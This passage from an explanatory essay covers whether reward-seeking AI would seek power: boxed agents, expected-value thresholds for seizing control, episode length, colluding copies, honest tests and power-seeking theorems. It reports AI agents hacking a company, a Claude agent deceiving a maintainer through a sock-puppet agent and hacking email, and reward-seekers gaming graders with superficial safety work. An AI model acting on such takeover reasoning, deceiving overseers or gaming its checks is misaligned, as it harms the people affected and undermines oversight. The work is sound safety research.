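Mallen considers the idea promising but speculative. An AI with a guaranteed score might become less useful, and if it also had a more ambitious hidden goal, satisfying its desire for reward might give that goal more influence over its behavior. An AI whose goal is easy to satisfy is also easier to bribe. A rival company, or another AI that wanted to take over, could promise it reward in exchange for help.

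### An agent in a sealed room

Designers could also try to make outside power useless to a reward-maximiser. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence") that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise its total reward for the current episode only. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

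BoMAI might be able to persuade the operator to do almost anything. But the operator can't affect the outside world without leaving the room, and by then the rewards for that episode are fixed. Even if BoMAI found a sure way to take over the world, doing so would not increase the total reward it maximises. It could still gain by misleading the operator inside the room, for instance with an answer that is convincing but wrong.

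Cohen and colleagues point out a loophole. Like the agent with the camera, BoMAI has to work out whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number the computer stores in memory. If it took its reward to be the stored number, it might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that later changed that number. So the distality problem arises even in a sealed room, and how the agent resolves it determines whether it has any interest in the outside world.

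Their remedy is to make BoMAI favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. If a model needs L cells of memory for this, its initial probability is proportional to

βᴸ

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts out about a million times less probable, other things being equal. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually use only models that give it no reason to interfere outside.

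The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the dangerous models, if accurate enough, always need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. It covers only the long run, so BoMAI might be ambitious in its early episodes. The design also needs far too much computation to build. BoMAI is still a good counterexample to the idea that a highly capable reward-maximiser must seek power over the world.

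### Holding on to a reward

For an agent that can reach the outside world, the value of seizing control depends on how much this would reduce the risk of losing its reward and how likely the attempt is to fail. Suppose an agent is keeping its reward at 1 per step, but after each step there is a 1% chance that it loses the reward for good, perhaps because the owner removes the nozzle. Seizing control would cut this risk to 0.1%, but the attempt has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the agent with nothing.

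If s is the chance of keeping the reward from one step to the next, the expected total over n steps is

1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − sⁿ)/(1 − s)

With no time limit, this becomes 1/(1 − s). An agent that leaves things alone expects 1/0.01 = 100. One that tries to seize control expects 0.9 × 1/0.001 = 900.

| Steps the agent cares about | Expected total if it leaves things alone | Expected total if it tries to seize control |
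|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 25 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 85.7 |
| No limit | 100 | 900 |

The agent with ten steps will probably keep its reward to the end anyway, so the extra security from seizing control isn't worth a 10% chance of losing everything at the start. From about 25 steps onward, seizing control is the better choice, and its advantage grows with the number of steps.

The risk of failure matters much more to the short-sighted agent. With no time limit, the agent does better by trying to seize control even if the attempt fails 89% of the time, but with ten steps the chance of failure must be below about 4%. A short horizon therefore protects people much less from an agent that is almost sure to succeed than from one that might well fail.

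Discounting has an effect like that of a shorter horizon. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the totals with no time limit become 1/(1 − 0.99γ) without seizing control and 0.9/(1 − 0.999γ) with it. For γ = 0.9, these are about 9.2 and 8.9. For γ = 0.99, they are about 50 and 82. Seizing control gives the higher total only when γ is above roughly 0.93.

Now suppose the developers supply the reward freely, and the agent's risk of losing it without a takeover falls to 0.1% per step. With no time limit, leaving things alone is worth 1,000 and seizing control is still worth 900, so the agent has no reason to fight. But if the risk falls only to 0.2%, leaving things alone is worth 500, and the agent does better by seizing control. The developers have to keep the risk below 1 in 900 per step to remove that incentive. If the agent could cut its own risk to 0.01% by taking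 over, the threshold would be 1 in 9,000.

Whether the agent seeks power therefore depends on how the developers' reliability compares with what the agent could achieve by force. Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Mallen doubts that a vastly superhuman AI would rely on people even for a reward that is easy for them to provide, because people are unpredictable and may be about to build something more powerful.

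### Actions, episodes and deployments

Several kinds of AI could score equally high in training and still care about very different timespans. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, compares some simplified types.

| Type | What it wants | What it could gain from a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Return-on-the-action seeker | High reward following its present action | Very little, since a single action is hardly ever enough to take over |
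| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward on the present episode | It depends on how long the episode is |
| Deployment influence-seeker | To be the AI that does the work once people are using it | Nobody could replace it |
| Schemer | Some long-term result | The resources to bring the result about |

The return on an action at time t is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

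Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action in the episode then has the same return (ignoring the discount), so an AI that cares about the return on each action behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. Measuring the grader gap, as Højmark and colleagues did, couldn't distinguish them either. Mallen suggests that developers could favour the first, more short-sighted type by adding a separate approval score to each action during training. That might make an AI safer without making it less useful.

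For the type that cares about the whole episode, the likelihood of power-seeking depends heavily on what it takes an episode to be. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward, which needn't match a single conversation or task. If developers reward a model separately for writing a program and for checking it, the writing and the checking are two episodes. If they score the combined result of a hundred conversations, all hundred belong to the same episode. An AI that earns its reward for one small piece of software probably has no time to take over anything before the reward arrives, while one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode might have months to try.

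The AI may also be unsure how long its episode will last. Suppose the agent in the calculation thinks its episode will almost certainly last ten steps, but sees a 1% chance that it never ends. Leaving things alone is then worth about 10.5, and seizing control about 17.9. Any chance above roughly 0.08% makes seizing control the better choice, because the possible gain in an endless episode is so large. This applies to an agent that averages over all the possibilities without discounting. BoMAI plans using only its single most probable model, so it would ignore a 1% chance.

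Once people are using an AI, it may receive no reward at all. Mallen thinks it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do then, although it might carry on as if still in training. Or developers may keep training the AI on its real work. If they base its reward on how well the whole deployment goes, they could teach it that the deployment is one long episode. Mallen suggests dividing large projects into small, separately rewarded tasks, but expects this to make the AIs collaborate less well.

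### Many copies and one takeover

A model may not be able to take over within one short episode, but a company can run many thousands of copies of it. Each copy's selfishness makes it harder for them to work together. Suppose a joint takeover is almost certain to succeed and would raise every copy's reward from 9 to 10, but each copy that helps has a 2% chance of getting caught and receiving nothing. A copy that helps can expect 9.8. If the takeover benefits every copy equally, a copy that stays out gets 10, so each would rather leave the work to the others. If only the helpers get 10, a copy that stays out gets 9, so helping is better.

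The copies that end up in control of the rewards would have to honour such a deal after they no longer needed anyone's help. Philosophers call this kind of problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver on reaching town but will have no selfish reason to pay after arriving. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because the copies would give up almost nothing by rewarding their helpers. Slight concern for the others, or just a habit of keeping good bargains, could be enough to make them honour the deal.

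A swarm of OpenAI agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, interviews one of three people who investigated the attack. In another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Ryan Greenblatt debated at length whether this sort of reward hacking would extend to superintelligent AIs teaming up to take over the world. Hacking one company is very far from taking over the world, but the incident makes it risky to assume that agents trained for reward will each work alone.

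### The honest test

Mallen and Shlegeris suggested using a believable offer to distinguish reward-seekers from AIs that want to be deployed. In one version, called an "honest test", developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training process, inside an isolated computer system. An AI that seeks reward on the episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it understands that the developers will then refuse to deploy it.

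The AI may not believe the offer, even though it is real. For all the AI knows, the developers will stop it as soon as it touches the reward and then train it not to try again. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.8 for carrying on with its ordinary work, 1 for accepting a real offer and 0 for accepting a false one. It should accept only if it is more than 80% sure that the offer is real. An AI that expects 0.95 from its ordinary work would have to be more than 95% sure, so the test may work worst on the AIs that do their ordinary work best.

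Developers could build a reputation for keeping their word, or train the AI to trust them, though Mallen isn't confident that either would work. If they punish every AI that accepts the offer, they may teach later AIs that it is a trick.

A deployment influence-seeker would decline even an offer it believed, so using the test to decide which AIs to keep could leave developers with a more dangerous mixture. For example, 100 candidate AIs might include 60 that seek reward on the episode, 10 that seek influence and 30 that want what their developers intended. If the test exposes 54 of the reward-seekers and none of the others, and developers discard those 54, the share with unintended goals falls from 70% to 35%, but the share that seek influence rises from 10% to 22%.

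Influence could also become an AI's goal during deployment. Mallen argues that an AI with short-term goals does little to preserve them, whereas an AI with a long-term goal has reason to spread it to other copies through shared notes or memory. The long-term goal might arise in only one copy, by chance or because someone gave that copy an unusually ambitious task. Mallen mentions a precedent for this kind of spread, a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. That shows an unwanted trait can spread, but it is weak evidence that a plan to take over would.

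Wanting to be the AI that people use is a world-directed goal, because no reading or reward could satisfy it if the developers had switched to another model. So the drift that worries Mallen is away from input-directed goals. This gives the second step some support, because the purest reward-seekers are among the safer types, but it also means that an AI that starts out wanting only reward may not stay that way.

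### Harm without a bid for power

An AI can do serious damage in pursuit of a score without wanting lasting control. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from a November 2026 lecture by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also hacked the maintainer's email.

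The agent took control of an email account, but apparently only to finish its challenge. The story doesn't show whether it wanted a high score or just to complete the challenge, so it isn't clear evidence about input-directed goals. But either goal would have given the agent the same reason to deceive the maintainer.

Mallen expects the main near-term danger to be less dramatic. An AI that wants good scores will do well only at what its graders can check. In AI safety research, where checking is hard, it may produce work that looks thorough but isn't, and developers may rely on that work when they build more powerful systems. Work on making AI more capable is easier to check, because researchers can run the new system and measure its performance. Reward-seekers might therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Mallen allows that sloppy work could also help, if it slowed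 AI development enough to give people more time.

### Doubts about takeover, and a warning

Part of the case that AI systems will seek power comes from mathematical theorems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that these theorems prove much less than the case requires. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it, let alone permanently disempower humanity. Money would also help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the law.

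One model Thorstad criticizes, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions filled with bits. A bit can be 1 (unspent), 0 (spent) or X (disordered). The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere else. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives more weight to some regions than to others, so it takes energy from the regions that matter less to it and uses it to improve the ones that matter more. Thorstad objects that designers could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would then move resources toward people. Thorstad also finds it odd to imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against doing so.

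These objections are most reassuring about agents that care somewhat about people. An agent with a purely input-directed goal gives the human region no weight of its own, and Thorstad accepts that an agent indifferent to humanity wouldn't treat it well. But a small goal can be harmless in the same model, because an agent that cares about only one region gains nothing by burning bits elsewhere if every bit in that region is already 1.

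A later theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues (2021) suggests that, among agents with many different reward functions, most would do best by keeping their options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that such behavior is still far from seeking control over humanity. If he is right, goals about the world are less dangerous in general than many people fear, and the second step offers less of an advantage.

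Christiano is much more worried. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening of his Toronto lectures, where he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who tried to stop them as powerless as one person against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as they can. In an interview published a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated the risk over the next year as closer to 10% than 1%, and gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year if development doesn't slow.

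These figures are one expert's judgement, not the result of a theorem or experiment, but they bear on the second step in two ways. Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton trace the problem to training that encourages AI systems to get high scores instead of helping people, so Christiano evidently isn't reassured that an AI might want only a score. And if superintelligence arrives that soon, the 10% chance of failure used in the calculation could soon be far too high. If the chance of failure is below about 4%, even the agent that cares about only ten steps does better by seizing control.

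### Goals of the same size

That calculation doesn't depend on the reward being an input. If the agent valued each day the soil was moist, with the same risks, the expected totals would still be 9.6 and 9.0 over ten days, and 100 and 900 with no time limit. A paperclip maximiser seems more dangerous than a model that wants a good score on its homework mainly because it wants far more, for far longer. An agent that wanted ten paperclips by noon would be about as harmless as the homework model, while one that wanted its reward to stay at 1 forever would have much the same reasons to take over as the paperclip maximiser.

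If wanting inputs makes a difference in itself, it must change the agent's risks or what the agent has to give up. It can raise the risk that the agent loses what it has. For example, the greenhouse owner also wants moist soil, so the owner will help an agent that waters the bed but try to stop one that only wets the probe. Suppose the honest agent has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its moist soil, the faker has a 5% chance per day of losing its nozzle, and seizing control is worth 900 to each, as before. With no time limit, leaving things alone is worth 1,000 to the honest agent but only 20 to the faker, so only the faker gains by seizing control, and the input-directed goal is much more dangerous. The difference would disappear if the owner also objected to what the world-directed agent wanted, such as a greenhouse full of paperclips.

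Wanting inputs can also make an agent easier to satisfy. In a drought, keeping soil moist might use water that the neighbours need, while giving the agent a high number takes nothing from anyone. If the owner is willing to supply that number, and the agent trusts the owner to keep doing so, the agent has little reason to fight. An agent that wants moist soil could still come into conflict with the neighbours.

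Reward also has a practical advantage, because it arrives at a definite time. BoMAI's rewards are fixed before the door opens, whereas an agent that wanted a patient outside the room to recover would still care what happened afterwards. But designers can also put a deadline on a goal about the world, such as keeping the bed moist until the end of the day. And a reward-seeker that came to treat its whole deployment as one episode would no longer have a deadline that kept it from seeking power.
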